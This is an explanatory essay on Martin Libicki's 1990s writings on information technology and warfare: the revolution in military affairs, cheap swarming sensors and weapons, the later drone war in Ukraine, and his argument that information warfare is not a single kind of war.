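# Martin Libicki's 1990s writings on information technology and the future of war

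## What was the "revolution in military affairs", and where did Libicki's work fit in?

Martin Libicki is an American analyst of technology and war. In 1994 and 1995, as a senior fellow at the National Defense University in Washington, he wrote two short monographs and co-edited a book on how cheap computers, sensors and networks would change warfare. American defence planners were then arguing about a "revolution in military affairs", meaning a change in technology, doctrine and organisation large enough to make older ways of fighting uncompetitive. The revolution they had in mind would come from information technology, and many thought it had already begun in the 1991 war against Iraq.

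### The Gulf War as the model

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq and its army for 43 days starting on January 17, 1991, and the main ground campaign took up only the last 100 hours. According to *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the Pentagon's final report to Congress, Iraq had the fourth largest army in the world and lost roughly 3,800 tanks. American forces lost fifteen tanks in combat.

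Both sides in the Gulf had plenty of what military writers call platforms, which are large, usually crewed vehicles, such as tanks, ships and aircraft, that carry sensors and weapons together. The coalition also had precision-guided munitions, which are bombs, shells or missiles that steer themselves to a target or to given coordinates. American aircraft had used them in 1972 to destroy bridges in Hanoi that had survived repeated attacks, but nobody had used them in such numbers before. Coalition aircraft crippled much of Iraq's command and control, the headquarters, people and communication links through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. American forces also had satellite navigation, thermal sights and JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar picks out distant vehicles on the ground. They could often find and destroy Iraqi forces before the Iraqis could return fire. The Department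 of Defense attributed this largely to a "military-technological revolution", which it compared to the arrival of the tank, the aeroplane and the aircraft carrier.

The same report to Congress lists many reasons for caution about how much one war could prove. The coalition had months to deploy. It fought in open desert, mostly free of civilians, against an isolated enemy that had older equipment and chose to stay put, and nobody interfered with the coalition's satellites. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office were harsher about the weapons themselves. Their report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), found that guided munitions made up only 8 percent of the tonnage dropped but 84 percent of the total munitions cost. The coalition dropped an average of more than 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target that analysts assessed as successfully destroyed,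 far more than one bomb per target. Cloud, smoke and even high humidity degraded the sensors, and pilots reported that they could not always tell a tank from a truck, or a live target from a dead one.

None of this makes the victory any less lopsided. But anyone who took the war as proof of a revolution was relying on an unusually helpful enemy and unusually helpful ground. (The auditors' public report appeared in July 1996, after all three of Libicki's works.)

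### From the Soviet General Staff to the Pentagon

The idea was Soviet and predated the war. Dima Adamsky, in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, traces it to the planning for a war in Europe. Soviet forces meant to attack in successive waves, or echelons. From the mid-1970s, American and NATO planners looked for a way to hit the later waves with precision weapons far behind the front, before they could join the battle. Western officers saw this as a useful new tactic, but Soviet theorists saw it as the third military revolution of the twentieth century, after the mechanisation of land and air forces and the coming of nuclear missiles. They called it the "military-technical revolution".

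Its best-known advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977. Watts (2011), in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, quotes him predicting in 1984 that conventional weapons would become at least ten times more destructive, bringing their effect close to that of weapons of mass destruction. This would be achieved through what the Soviets called a reconnaissance-strike complex, a network in which radars and other sensors watch a wide area, automated command systems turn what they detect into orders, and long-range guided missiles carry out the orders. The gain comes from joining the parts, which shortens the time between detecting a target and destroying it. A defender with such a network can strike an attacking army while it is still assembling. Adamsky warns against reading this as merely a reply to NATO, because the Soviet discussion started before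 the Western doctrines had taken shape. But his chapter also shows Soviet officers looking to Western technology for evidence.

The Americans were building reconnaissance-strike complexes, and the Soviets were theorising about them. Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared the long-term military position of the United States with that of its rivals. His staff picked up the Soviet writings in the mid to late 1970s. In the foreword to Andrew Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Marshall recalls that the Soviets seemed so worried about these complexes that his staff thought more American investment in them would be a good way to worry the Soviets further. In 1991 Marshall asked Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to assess whether the Soviet theorists were right. The assessment circulated in July 1992 and was published ten years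 later.

Krepinevich answered yes, but argued that new technology makes a revolution only when armed forces also find new ways of operating and reorganise themselves to use it. His best evidence is the period between the world wars. Other countries also had tanks, aircraft and radios, but on land only Germany built its way of fighting around them, and it dominated land warfare from 1939 to 1942. At sea, both the United States and Japan grasped what aircraft carriers could do, so neither gained that kind of dominance over the other. On this account, armed forces gain an advantage by adapting, and the advantage is largest when their rivals do not adapt.

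Krepinevich guessed that the United States after the Gulf War was at the equivalent of the early 1920s. He compared the war to Cambrai, the First World War battle that gave a first glimpse of what massed tanks might do. American forces had needed nearly six months to join up their systems, and even then had realised only a fraction of their potential. They had also struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Krepinevich complained that hardly anyone had written down how to fight with the systems that were on the way, and Libicki and others spent the next few years trying to fill that gap.

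A weakness of Krepinevich's argument is that it is very hard to refute, because he allowed the change several decades and conceded that its decisive battle had not yet happened. The word "technical" in the original label also made people think of equipment alone, so the Pentagon's analysts switched to "revolution in military affairs", another phrase from the Soviet literature.

### Other accounts of war in the information age

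By the mid-1990s the idea had spread well beyond Marshall's office. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler brought it to a wide public in *War and Anti-War* (1993), which argued that societies fight the way they make wealth, so an economy built on information would produce a new kind of war. Libicki (1995), in *What Is Information Warfare?*, observed that the revolution had taken on "almost totemic importance" in American defence thinking. He thought part of the appeal was that the Tofflers' theory comforted people who feared that the United States was losing its lead in industry but believed that it still led in handling information.

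John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt approached the subject through organisation. *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993) proposed two terms. "Cyberwar", which today usually suggests hacking, had the far wider meaning of basing military operations on information: learning everything about the enemy while hiding yourself, disrupting the communications it depends on, and rebuilding your own forces as networks in which small units take the initiative and the commander still sees the overall picture. "Netwar" was conflict between societies, or between governments and non-state groups, over what a population knows or believes. Examples included US broadcasts to Cuba and Cuba's networks of sympathisers abroad.

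Arquilla and Ronfeldt's model army was that of the thirteenth-century Mongols, who were almost always outnumbered. Mongol riders kept commanders hundreds of miles apart in daily contact, and the Mongols struck where they chose. Arquilla and Ronfeldt used the example to argue that organisation matters at least as much as equipment, against writers who expected robots and "brilliant" weapons to take over the battlefield. Libicki counted their essay among the seminal works on information warfare, but he remarked in a footnote that if Genghis Khan was already doing it, the "coming" in the title had better include "came". The remark points to an obvious objection, that if the Mongols managed cyberwar on horseback, it is unclear what the computer adds. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's answer was that new technology makes an old advantage far more decisive, though they admitted that their concept was still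 too speculative to define precisely.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt's criticism of what other theorists left out was better founded. In *A New Epoch—and Spectrum—of Conflict* (1997), they noted that writers on the revolution in military affairs mostly discussed large wars between regular forces and had much less to say about guerrillas, terrorists and criminal networks.

### Libicki's post and the three publications

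Libicki worked at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the research arm of the National Defense University, which is part of the Department of Defense. The institute published papers to provoke discussion of security policy after the Cold War, and each carried a notice that the opinions were the author's own. This gave Libicki room to speculate, and it means his work does not represent Pentagon policy. He specialized there in industrial economics and information technology, an unusual background for a theorist of war, which shows in how often he asks what a device costs and who else can buy it.

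After twelve years at the university, he moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. NSI (2016) lists him as a senior management scientist there from 1998 to 2016. According to the U.S. Naval Academy's *Dr. Martin Libicki*, he then held the academy's Keyser Chair of cybersecurity studies, and his books include the 2016 textbook *Cyberspace in Peace and War*.

The three works came out in different forms and are easy to mix up. *The Mesh and the Net*, published in March 1994, was number 28 of the McNair Papers, the institute's monograph series, and the only one of the three to appear there. A brief first version of *What Is Information Warfare?* followed in May 1995, coincidentally also as number 28, but in the Strategic Forum series. The full-length version is dated August 1995 on its title page but was first printed that October. It came from the institute's Center for Advanced Concepts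 and Technology, which worked mainly on problems of command and control. The center's parent directorate also housed a School for Information Warfare and Strategy, so Libicki's doubts about information warfare came from the same directorate that taught it.

The last of the three, Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, is an edited book, also from October 1995. Stuart Johnson, who directed the institute's research, wrote the opening chapter, and Libicki wrote the long essay that follows. Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, wrote the introduction. He used it to promote his "system of systems", a plan to join sensors, command networks and precision weapons into one capability.

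### Less money, and a dispute about who would follow

Owens had a practical reason to want a revolution. In the opening chapter of *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, Johnson reports that American spending on new weapons and equipment had fallen from more than $120 billion in 1986 to under $50 billion in 1995. The total defence budget was 35 percent smaller than a decade earlier, and the forces were about 40 percent smaller than in 1991. Sending another force the size of the one that fought Iraq would have taken 80 percent of the active army and air force, yet official policy still required the military to be able to fight two such wars at nearly the same time. Johnson also expected many attack helicopters, bombers, submarines and transport aircraft to be obsolete within 10 to 15 years, because the Pentagon was buying replacements too slowly in every major category.

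He proposed substituting knowledge for mass. If American forces could see an invading army clearly from the start, they might stop it from further away, with fewer munitions and troops. He presented this as a cheaper way to fight, but gave no estimate in his chapter of what the sensors and networks would cost. Owens argued that most of the programmes were already funded, and that the real dispute was over how fast to proceed and which other programmes should lose funding.

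Owens also believed that the United States could complete the revolution years, perhaps decades, before any other country. Libicki had given a reason to doubt this in 1994. He argued that the end of the Cold War had left governments with less motive to develop military technology just as commercial information technology was speeding up, and that military electronics had already begun to lag behind what the public could buy. A lead based on commercial products is hard to keep, and Libicki expected that once one country showed what the new tools could do in battle, others would try to follow close behind.

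Libicki's *The Mesh and the Net* asks what happens to armed conflict when computing and communication cost almost nothing. His *What Is Information Warfare?* asks whether the activities given that name are a single kind of war. *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, which he wrote with other contributors, asks how the United States would fight if it could see almost everything of military importance on a battlefield.

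## Why did The Mesh and the Net expect small, cheap devices to defeat tanks, ships and aircraft?

Libicki based *The Mesh and the Net* on the assumption that computing, data storage, sensing and communication would soon be so small and cheap that cost would no longer limit what armed forces did with them. He called this assumption "free silicon". The number of computer instructions per second that a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1950 and 1980, and every sixteen to twenty months after that. A thousandfold improvement takes about sixteen years at the faster rate and thirty at the slower one, so if the rapid progress of the early 1990s slowed down, the same change would still come, but later.

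### Why many small devices rather than a few good ones?

Libicki argued, partly on economic grounds, that cheap computing would favour small weapons, even though an army could also put better computers into its tanks. Industrial goods tend to be better value when they are big. A full-sized aircraft carrier, for example, launches far more planes than a small one and costs only slightly more. Computers followed the same rule until the late 1970s, when doubling the price of a computer still bought about four times the power. The microprocessor reversed the rule, because chips made by the million gave more computing per dollar than any mainframe.

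Libicki based one argument on the physics of radar. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance to the target, because the beam spreads on the way out and the echo spreads on the way back. A radar ten times closer therefore needs only a ten-thousandth of the power. Libicki compared one radar that reaches 100 miles with a hundred radars that each reach ten. Together, the small radars cover the same area with a hundredth of the power. (Real circles overlap or leave gaps, so the true number would be somewhat higher.) He did not claim that small radars are always better. If each one needs its own guards, a hundred of them may cost far more than one large radar.

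He also argued that a force made of many parts needs fewer spares. Suppose each unit works 90 percent of the time, and a commander wants to be 99 percent sure of having enough working units. If one large unit does the whole job, the commander has to buy two, which is 100 percent spare capacity. If ten small units share the job, fourteen are enough, or 40 percent spare capacity, because the chance that at least ten work is about 99.1 percent. This calculation assumes that the units fail independently. That is roughly true of flat batteries, but a jammer or a software fault can disable all fourteen at once.

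An enemy can find one large object more easily than each of a hundred small ones. A valuable object also needs protection, which makes it more expensive, so a navy can afford fewer and has to protect each one even more. Libicki's example was the carrier battle group, in which about ten billion dollars' worth of ships and planes could support just 24 attack aircraft.

### From pop-up warfare to fire ants

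The battlefield chapter of the monograph, *The Small and the Many* (1994), describes three stages. Libicki called the first "pop-up warfare", in which both sides have precision-guided munitions and can hit whatever they can locate. Everyone therefore hides, comes out briefly to move or shoot, and hides again. He concluded that if Iraq had had even a fraction of America's capabilities in the Gulf War, American surface ships would have been nearly useless close to shore.

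With the Soviet Union gone, Libicki expected the United States to spend a decade or two fighting much weaker opponents. That would give it time to build the Mesh, a network of many sensors laid over a battlefield, fine enough to detect ever smaller objects. At first the Mesh would work alongside satellites, large radar aircraft and other platforms. Libicki wondered whether an enemy might surrender after watching live television pictures of himself trying to hide.

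But a radar aircraft is large and slow and emits a lot of radiation, so an enemy will eventually shoot it down. That leads to "fire-ant warfare", in which masses of cheap sensors, emitters and small projectiles replace large platforms. The name echoes work at MIT on robots that resembled ants more than people. Libicki imagined sensors the size of bottle caps, emitters the size of soda straws and projectiles the size of Coke bottles. Each sensor would do one simple thing, such as listen or smell, and the network would combine the sensors' readings to determine whether they had detected a tank.

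The projectiles would also get cheaper. Guidance and control made up as much as 90 percent of the cost of a precision-guided munition, mostly because the weapon had to find the target for itself. A weapon that received the target's exact position from the network would not need most of that equipment, so an army could afford enough of these weapons to overwhelm a well-defended target.

All of this depends on finding the targets, and Libicki expected searchers to gain the advantage over hiders. A searcher has to amplify the signals that a hider tries to suppress. Better computers help with amplifying, and he saw nothing comparable that would keep making suppression cheaper. Using several kinds of sensor also makes hiding harder, because a trick that reduces one signal may leave another unchanged or even strengthen it. At the extreme, he argued, sensors placed close enough together must eventually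 detect anything. That is true, but he admitted that the arrangements he used to illustrate it might not be worth the money.

The simplest way to destroy a tank would be for a sensor to broadcast the tank's position to a missile elsewhere. A sensor might also cling to the hull as a homing beacon, or crawl to a weak spot and foul the air intake or smear the optics. Drones would do much of the searching, and Libicki thought a cost-conscious army would prefer many good drones to a few great ones. Aircraft would face floating sensors the size of a handkerchief, too numerous to shoot down. Ships would have to sweep the sea for miles around, which would slow them badly.

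### Libicki's own doubts

A tank carries its sensors, computer and gun in one hull, but the parts of a Mesh communicate across open ground, usually by radio, which an enemy can jam or fake. Libicki thought jamming was harder than it looks. An enemy who does not know where the transmitters are has to drown out signals in every direction, which takes so much power that the jammer becomes an easy target. The sensors could also change frequency, use light or sound, or stay silent for long periods. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, would protect against most faking.

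Libicki worried more about decoys. A decoy only has to resemble a tank in the respects that the enemy's software checks. An attacker can discover these by sending out many decoys and seeing which ones draw fire, though the defender can confuse him by letting a few real tanks through. Such probing takes time, so Libicki expected invaders to move very slowly. His later idea of the semantic attack, which leaves a system running normally but giving wrong answers, is close to this use of decoys.

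If neither side could advance, the war might become a mutual siege. Each side could keep the other's army out and still bombard the other's cities and infrastructure from a distance. Armies would also disguise their supply ships as merchant ships. Libicki thought civilians would suffer badly from both practices, and said that taking soldiers off the battlefield would not make war safer for everyone else.

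The epilogue adds several ways the forecast could fail. Nuclear or microwave weapons might destroy electronics over a wide area, although the defender could often scatter new sensors afterwards. Some sensors work only when very cold, and the cooling equipment is bulky. Old systems also survive longer than they should, because people know how to use them and have already paid for them.

The most serious obstacle was the need for progress in artificial intelligence. Small chips could not replace large crewed platforms without it, and Libicki noted that enthusiasts and sceptics had both predicted it badly. He thought computers might do well at narrow tasks but that common sense was "still eons away". Given today's general-purpose AI models, "eons" looks far too long. But the Mesh mainly needed computers to recognise things, which is a narrow task, so this mistake barely weakens his argument.

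### Would people still decide when to fire?

Libicki thought that engineers could take people out of many or all of these decisions, but that nothing would force them to. Armed forces already accepted weapons of this kind. A mine explodes without anyone deciding at that moment to set it off, and the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles choose their own targets once the crew has switched them on. He asked how a ballistic missile, which leaves human control at launch, differs from a cruise missile that loiters until it finds something to destroy. One answer is that somebody has already chosen the ballistic missile's target. People now call the loitering missile an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

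American policy later treated mines and ships' guns much as Libicki did. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 required that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and that senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons. The directive did not cover mines, and it exempted from this approval supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. A missile that roamed in search of targets got no such exemption, so the Pentagon saw a difference where Libicki had doubted there was one. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They agreed on non-binding principles in 2019, and in 2023 the Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026.

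Libicki was right that armies don't have to reduce human control just because technology allows it, but an enemy can push them to do so. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that jamming in Ukraine led engineers to add guidance that steers a drone through the last part of its attack without the pilot. If a commander insists on a live link to every drone, some attacks will fail that an automated drone would have completed.

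### The Net

The Net was Libicki's name for civilian networks and the social ties and conflicts they make possible. His main military point was that the United States had spent heavily on satellite navigation, reconnaissance and secure communications, and that commercial services would soon offer much the same to anyone for far less. Washington could cut off access, but doing so would become politically harder every year. He still expected the Net to favour the United States on balance, partly because so much of its content would be American. The war in Ukraine supports his point about access, though it also shows that access can be cut off. Russia flew long-range drones using Starlink, an American company's satellite internet service, until Ukraine restricted this in February 2026. An analyst told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had nothing comparable and that the loss was game-changing.

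### Who read it, and who repeated it?

The monograph reached readers outside the Pentagon in late 1995, when Gary Stix cited it in a *Scientific American* article, *Fighting Future Wars* (1995). The article quoted Libicki complaining that he heard plenty of clever ideas for fighting another Gulf War and hardly any for fighting another Vietnam. John Young then posted a link and excerpts to the cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted encryption to protect privacy from governments and who were more interested in the Net than in the Mesh. In a reply, Mats (1995) was amazed that part of the Defense Department had published a passage on the decline of the state that a "crypto-anarchist" might have written. RAND later reprinted the battlefield chapter in *In Athena's Camp*, a collection on conflict in the information age.

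Very similar arguments came back about twenty years later. T. X. Hammes, who worked at Libicki's old university, contrasted the "small, many, and smart" with the "few and exquisite". Hammes (2014), in *The Future of Warfare*, calculated that the price of one Virginia-class submarine would buy 17,500 underwater drones of a type the US Navy was already adapting. Scharre (2015), in *Unleash the Swarm*, reported that in November 2014 a senior Pentagon official had asked the department's science advisers to compare large numbers of simple, disposable objects with small numbers of complex ones. Libicki had tried to answer almost exactly the same question in 1994, but neither Hammes nor Scharre seems to have got it from him. Hammes credited the idea of swarming drones to Arquilla and Ronfeldt, and War on the Rocks, which published both Hammes's and Scharre's essays, also gave Arquilla and Ronfeldt's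 work as a starting point for thinking about swarms.

The wording also recurred in later US military plans. Blank (2022), in *What's Plan B?*, praised a plan for "the small, the agile, and the many" from the head of US naval research. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and described them as "small, smart, cheap and many".

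### Did it arrive by 2010?

Libicki wrote that most elements of the new battlefield would arrive by 2010, though when anyone demonstrated them would depend on who was fighting whom. This was a good forecast for the components. Hammes mentions a hobbyist who in 2003 flew a satellite-guided model aeroplane from Newfoundland to Ireland on less than a gallon of fuel. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that a satellite navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980. But nobody had combined the components into a battlefield like Libicki's by 2010, when, according to Molloy, only three countries had armed drones. Ukrainian firms made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 they made 4.5 million "first-person view" drones alone, which are small aircraft that pilots steer through video goggles.

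The results seem to fit his argument about cost. Davis says one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as more than 130 such drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money destroys thirteen targets. He also cites reports that these drones account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, says that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. Zagorodnyuk is a former Ukrainian defence minister, and Molloy relied partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, so these figures come largely from people with reasons to think well of drones. But Russian behaviour also suggests that the drones are effective. The analyst Ruslan Pukhov, in Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025), says that neither army can now mass troops and equipment at the front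 or for 10 to 15 kilometres behind it, which roughly matches Libicki's description of pop-up warfare.

The mutual siege has also arrived. Zagorodnyuk thinks that drones currently favour the defender, and Russian assault groups often consist of a handful of soldiers. Russia has launched almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night, and Ukraine strikes targets deep inside Russia.

Davis explains why an attacker would send so many weapons at once with equations that the naval officer Wayne Hughes devised for missile battles. To find how many ships are disabled, the simplest version subtracts the number of missiles the defenders can shoot down from the number on target, then divides the remainder by the number of hits needed to disable one ship. If a ship can stop twenty missiles and survive one hit, twenty missiles do no damage, but twenty-two disable it. Beyond that threshold, a few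 more cheap weapons do much more damage, and a navy that has put most of its strength into a few ships can lose it in one attack.

Libicki was less accurate about the devices. He expected sensors and weapons to be separate, but a first-person-view drone carries a camera, a radio and a bomb, and usually has a human pilot. Small drones also chase individual soldiers, although he had expected people on foot to hold out longest, at least in cities, forests and mountains. He was closer on the network. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture. Libicki expected missiles to be cheap because they would only have to carry out the last step of an attack, and Zagorodnyuk says that many drones can be simple for the same reason.

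Libicki underestimated jamming. Molloy describes drones that mostly used two radio bands in 2023 and spread across 300 to 1,200 megahertz within about two years, faster than jammers could keep up. Some now trail a hair-thin optical fibre that connects them to the pilot and that no jammer can affect. Drone makers have mostly found ways around jamming, as Libicki thought they would, but only by redesigning their drones repeatedly.

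Full autonomy has come more slowly. Zagorodnyuk wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons were still immature and that most of the intelligence behind drone warfare was human. One limit is the electricity needed to run chips in the air, even if the chips themselves are nearly free. Davis estimates that a small drone carrying one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and a spare battery could run the chip for about ten seconds.

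### The case against a revolution

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues made the best-known academic objection in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). After studying Libya, Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, they concluded that drones are vulnerable to attack, need expensive support and trained operators, and can fail against an enemy that hides well. In a later article, Calcara and colleagues applied the argument specifically to larger drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2. Though uncrewed, these are platforms in Libicki's sense, and he would have expected air defences to shoot them down. But their point about hiding challenges his argument, because he expected hiding to keep getting harder.

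*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that drones in Ukraine were mostly human-piloted, poorly networked and limited to local effects. The political scientist Stephen Biddle had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that tank losses there were not unusual by the standards of the world wars, and that skilful use of cover and dispersion still mattered more than new weapons. Both were published before the largest growth in drone numbers. Molloy reports that Ukraine's drone use rose from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025.

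A newer objection comes from an article in War on the Rocks, which compares drones to medieval cavalry. On one account, cavalry dominated because the infantry of the time was bad. Drones may likewise dominate in Ukraine because neither army is good at coordinating tanks, infantry and artillery. This is hard to rule out without seeing how a better-trained army would do. But it does not explain very well why both armies have kept moving towards drones after years of practice and with strong reasons to find an alternative.

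Davis doubts that the battlefield will ever be fully transparent, because bad weather, electronic warfare and deception can still hide forces. Troops usually hide by spreading out, but Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine reported many drone kills even when Russian troops had dispersed. Nobody has published casualty figures by size of formation, so it is unclear how much dispersion protects troops.

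## Why did Libicki deny that information warfare is a single kind of war?

In the autumn of 1994 Libicki watched a Pentagon-sponsored war game about information warfare. One team played Red, an imaginary country of middling wealth that was good at electronics and was planning to attack a neighbour. The other team played Blue, the United States, which was the neighbour's ally. Blue's players prepared to hack Red's computers and considered taking down its banks, while Red's players prepared to manipulate opinion through the media. Libicki writes in *What Is Information Warfare?* that the two sides never fought each other, "even by accident". No one could show which operations would have worked, because neither side knew enough about the other's systems.

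Libicki concluded that people were using the name "information warfare" for seven different activities. He asked whether each was war in the ordinary sense, meaning a destructive struggle outside the law for control of a state's powers, actions or assets.

| Form | What it covers | Libicki's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control warfare | Striking enemy headquarters or cutting their links to the troops | Real |
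| Intelligence-based warfare | Feeding sensor data straight to weapons, and hiding from an enemy who does the same | Real |
| Electronic warfare | Jamming radar and radio; making and breaking codes | Real |
| Psychological warfare | Using information against people's minds | Real against commanders and troops; arguable against a nation's will or culture |
| Hacker warfare | Attacking civilian computers through their software | Potential |
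| Economic information warfare | Blockading a country's data, or dominating industries that depend on knowledge | Blockade potential; domination arguable |
| Cyberwarfare | Blackmail with personal files, semantic attack, simulated wars, combat between software characters | First two potential; last two unlikely |

Cyberwar, as people now use the term, is mostly what Libicki called hacker warfare, plus the hacking of military computers, which he counted as command-and-control warfare. He used "cyberwarfare" for a mixed set of futuristic ideas.

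### Why seven forms do not make one

Jamming a radar, writing propaganda and breaking into a bank's computers take different skills. Libicki thought "information warfare" was about as meaningful a category as "information worker". Thomas Rona, an early advocate, had defined it so broadly that it covered most human activity. Libicki thought this vagueness did practical harm, because advocates of one form could pass it off as the whole subject and inflate its importance. Planners might also conclude that the United States had to dominate information as it dominated the air.

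Libicki also doubted that attacks on information systems would be worth the effort. Networks of many machines were replacing central computers, so an attacker had more targets and gained less from hitting each one. By the end of the Gulf War, the coalition had more Iraqi command targets left to attack than at the start, though they were less important. Iraq turned out to have radios that Western oil contractors had left behind and rural telephone lines that bypassed the cities. Cutting off a headquarters can also backfire, because local commanders may fight better on their own and a leader who wants to surrender may be unable to tell his troops to stop.

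Libicki also expected encryption to favour the defender. The computing power needed to encrypt a message grows roughly as a fixed power of the key's length, while the power needed to break the code grows exponentially, so as keys get longer, breaking the code eventually takes more computing power than encrypting the message. If each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, moving from a 56-bit to an 80-bit key makes an exhaustive search about 17 million times longer. He predicted that contests between code makers and code breakers would soon be of only historical interest. The mathematics is sound, but spies can avoid having to break the code by breaking into the phone or computer where somebody reads the message.

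Dispersal has gone less far than Libicki expected. Many organisations now rely on the same few cloud services and security products. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. An attacker who controlled such an update could do at least as much damage.

Libicki accepted that one side could have better sensors, analysis and communications than the other, and called this superiority. Supremacy would mean keeping the enemy from using information at all, as the British navy contained the German surface fleet after the Battle of Jutland. He thought this made little more sense than supremacy in logistics, since having better trucks does not stop the enemy's from getting through. Jamming is a limited exception. If a radio spreads a 1.2-kilohertz signal across 120 megahertz, jamming it from the same distance without knowing which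 frequencies to target takes about 100,000 times the radio's power.

His last argument was about architecture, by which he meant both a system's wiring and the way its owners turn information into decisions. One commander may listen only to three trusted aides, while another has a large staff of analysts and a third studies the data himself. The same attack would affect each of them differently. The United States had months to study how Iraq used information, but a new enemy can appear in weeks. Even after an attack, the attacker may not know whether it achieved anything, which is why, Libicki wrote, field commanders like to see craters. He therefore argued that the United States should help to build a global information infrastructure, because it would understand other countries' systems better if it had helped to shape them.

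### The case for treating it as one

The armed forces, by contrast, were moving toward treating information warfare as a single kind of war. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, called information operations "the fifth dimension of warfare", and in October 1996 the Air Force made information superiority one of its six core competencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warfare in the Information Age* (1996) reported both, but said that nobody was yet sure what information warfare was. By 1999 the Pentagon had a joint manual on "information operations", and Government Executive's *Information warfare strategy takes shape* (1999) described the manual as driving the debate across the administration.

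Dan Kuehl, who taught at the National Defense University's School of Information Warfare and Strategy, complained in *Defining Information Power* (1997) that the official definition had changed in each of the school's three years. He proposed treating information as an environment, like the air or the sea, and information warfare as fighting to control and exploit it. On this definition, bombing a telephone exchange and disabling it with malicious code are both information warfare, although he conceded that the bombing is also air warfare. Kuehl rejected any account that made the term a mere umbrella for separate activities. He did not name Libicki, but that is very nearly Libicki's account. Libicki had already attacked the weakest part of Kuehl's analogy. Control of the air means keeping the enemy out, and nobody has explained how to do that with information in general.

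L. Scott Johnson, who worked for a CIA contractor, had a better reply, because it does not depend on control. Johnson argued in *Toward a Functional Model of Information Warfare* that the real target is always the enemy's decision process. Jamming a radio link first blocks a signal, then deprives a headquarters of information, and finally delays or distorts a decision. A planner can choose among jamming, hacking and propaganda according to the decision he wants to influence, so techniques that have little in common can serve one strategy. He compared information warfare to logistics around 1940, when armies had known the parts for millennia and were only beginning to combine them.

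This is a good argument for planning the activities together, but it worsens the problem of knowledge that Libicki raised. The attacker has to understand how the enemy's equipment works and also how the enemy makes decisions. Johnson admitted that some effects might be impossible to assess until the war was over and the enemy's records were open.

### The Information Corps

In 1995 Libicki was arguing partly against his own earlier views. Two years earlier, he and James Hazlett, a navy commander at the same institute, had proposed a new military organisation for information specialists in *Do We Need An Information Corps?* (Libicki and Hazlett, 1993). They expected weapons to become "fire support for information systems", reversing the usual relationship. Libicki adapted the article as the third chapter of *The Mesh and the Net*.

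Their first reason for wanting a corps was compatibility. Les Aspin, then secretary of defense, had complained that most of the military's systems for distributing intelligence images could not exchange data with each other. If every service designed its own drone sensors, somebody would have to reconcile the data later. A corps could set one standard from the start. It would also give the armed forces a single point of contact with the commercial networks they increasingly used.

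Another reason was that specialising in information could hurt an ambitious officer's career. In the Air Force, Libicki noted, fliers made up 25 percent of all officers but more than 90 percent of generals. He also expected the existing services to use computers mainly to improve their ships and aircraft, while a corps would have its own reasons to build the sensor network first.

The corps would mainly assemble one picture of the battlefield and give each user the relevant part. It would take over military satellites, mapping, weather forecasting, fixed sensors and parts of intelligence. Mobile equipment was harder to assign. An Aegis cruiser collects data that other forces can use, but it is also a warship, and Libicki could not say which of its crew should belong to the corps.

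Libicki saw serious objections to creating an information corps. The corps could complete few missions alone, and its members aboard a ship would answer to two chains of command. Services that lost their information staff to the corps might hire replacements, or ignore data they did not control. They would also have less reason to work with each other once the corps handled information sharing. His rule of thumb for radical reorganisation was "when in doubt, don't". He still recommended steps towards a corps, partly because the threat of losing people and money might push the services into solving the problems themselves.

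By 1995 Libicki defended only a narrower version of the information corps, which would manage the chain from sensors to weapons. It might advise on attacks, as economists had helped to choose bombing targets in the Second World War, but it would not carry them out. He had noticed that tank crews think the best weapon against a tank is another tank, and he feared that an information corps would similarly focus on fighting the enemy's information corps. In his May 1995 summary, he advised against forming a corps for information warfare until its members understood that fighting their counterparts was not their purpose.

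Libicki also warned that no Pentagon corps could cover more than about half of information warfare. Others kept asking whether to create a dedicated command, as Julian (1998) did in *Should We Create an Information Operations Command?*, a paper for the Marine Corps War College. The Congressional Research Service's *Information Warfare* (2018) supports Libicki's warning. It describes a continuing debate in Washington over whether the military should lead, since much of the work is propaganda, which the State Department and the US Information Agency had handled during the Cold War.

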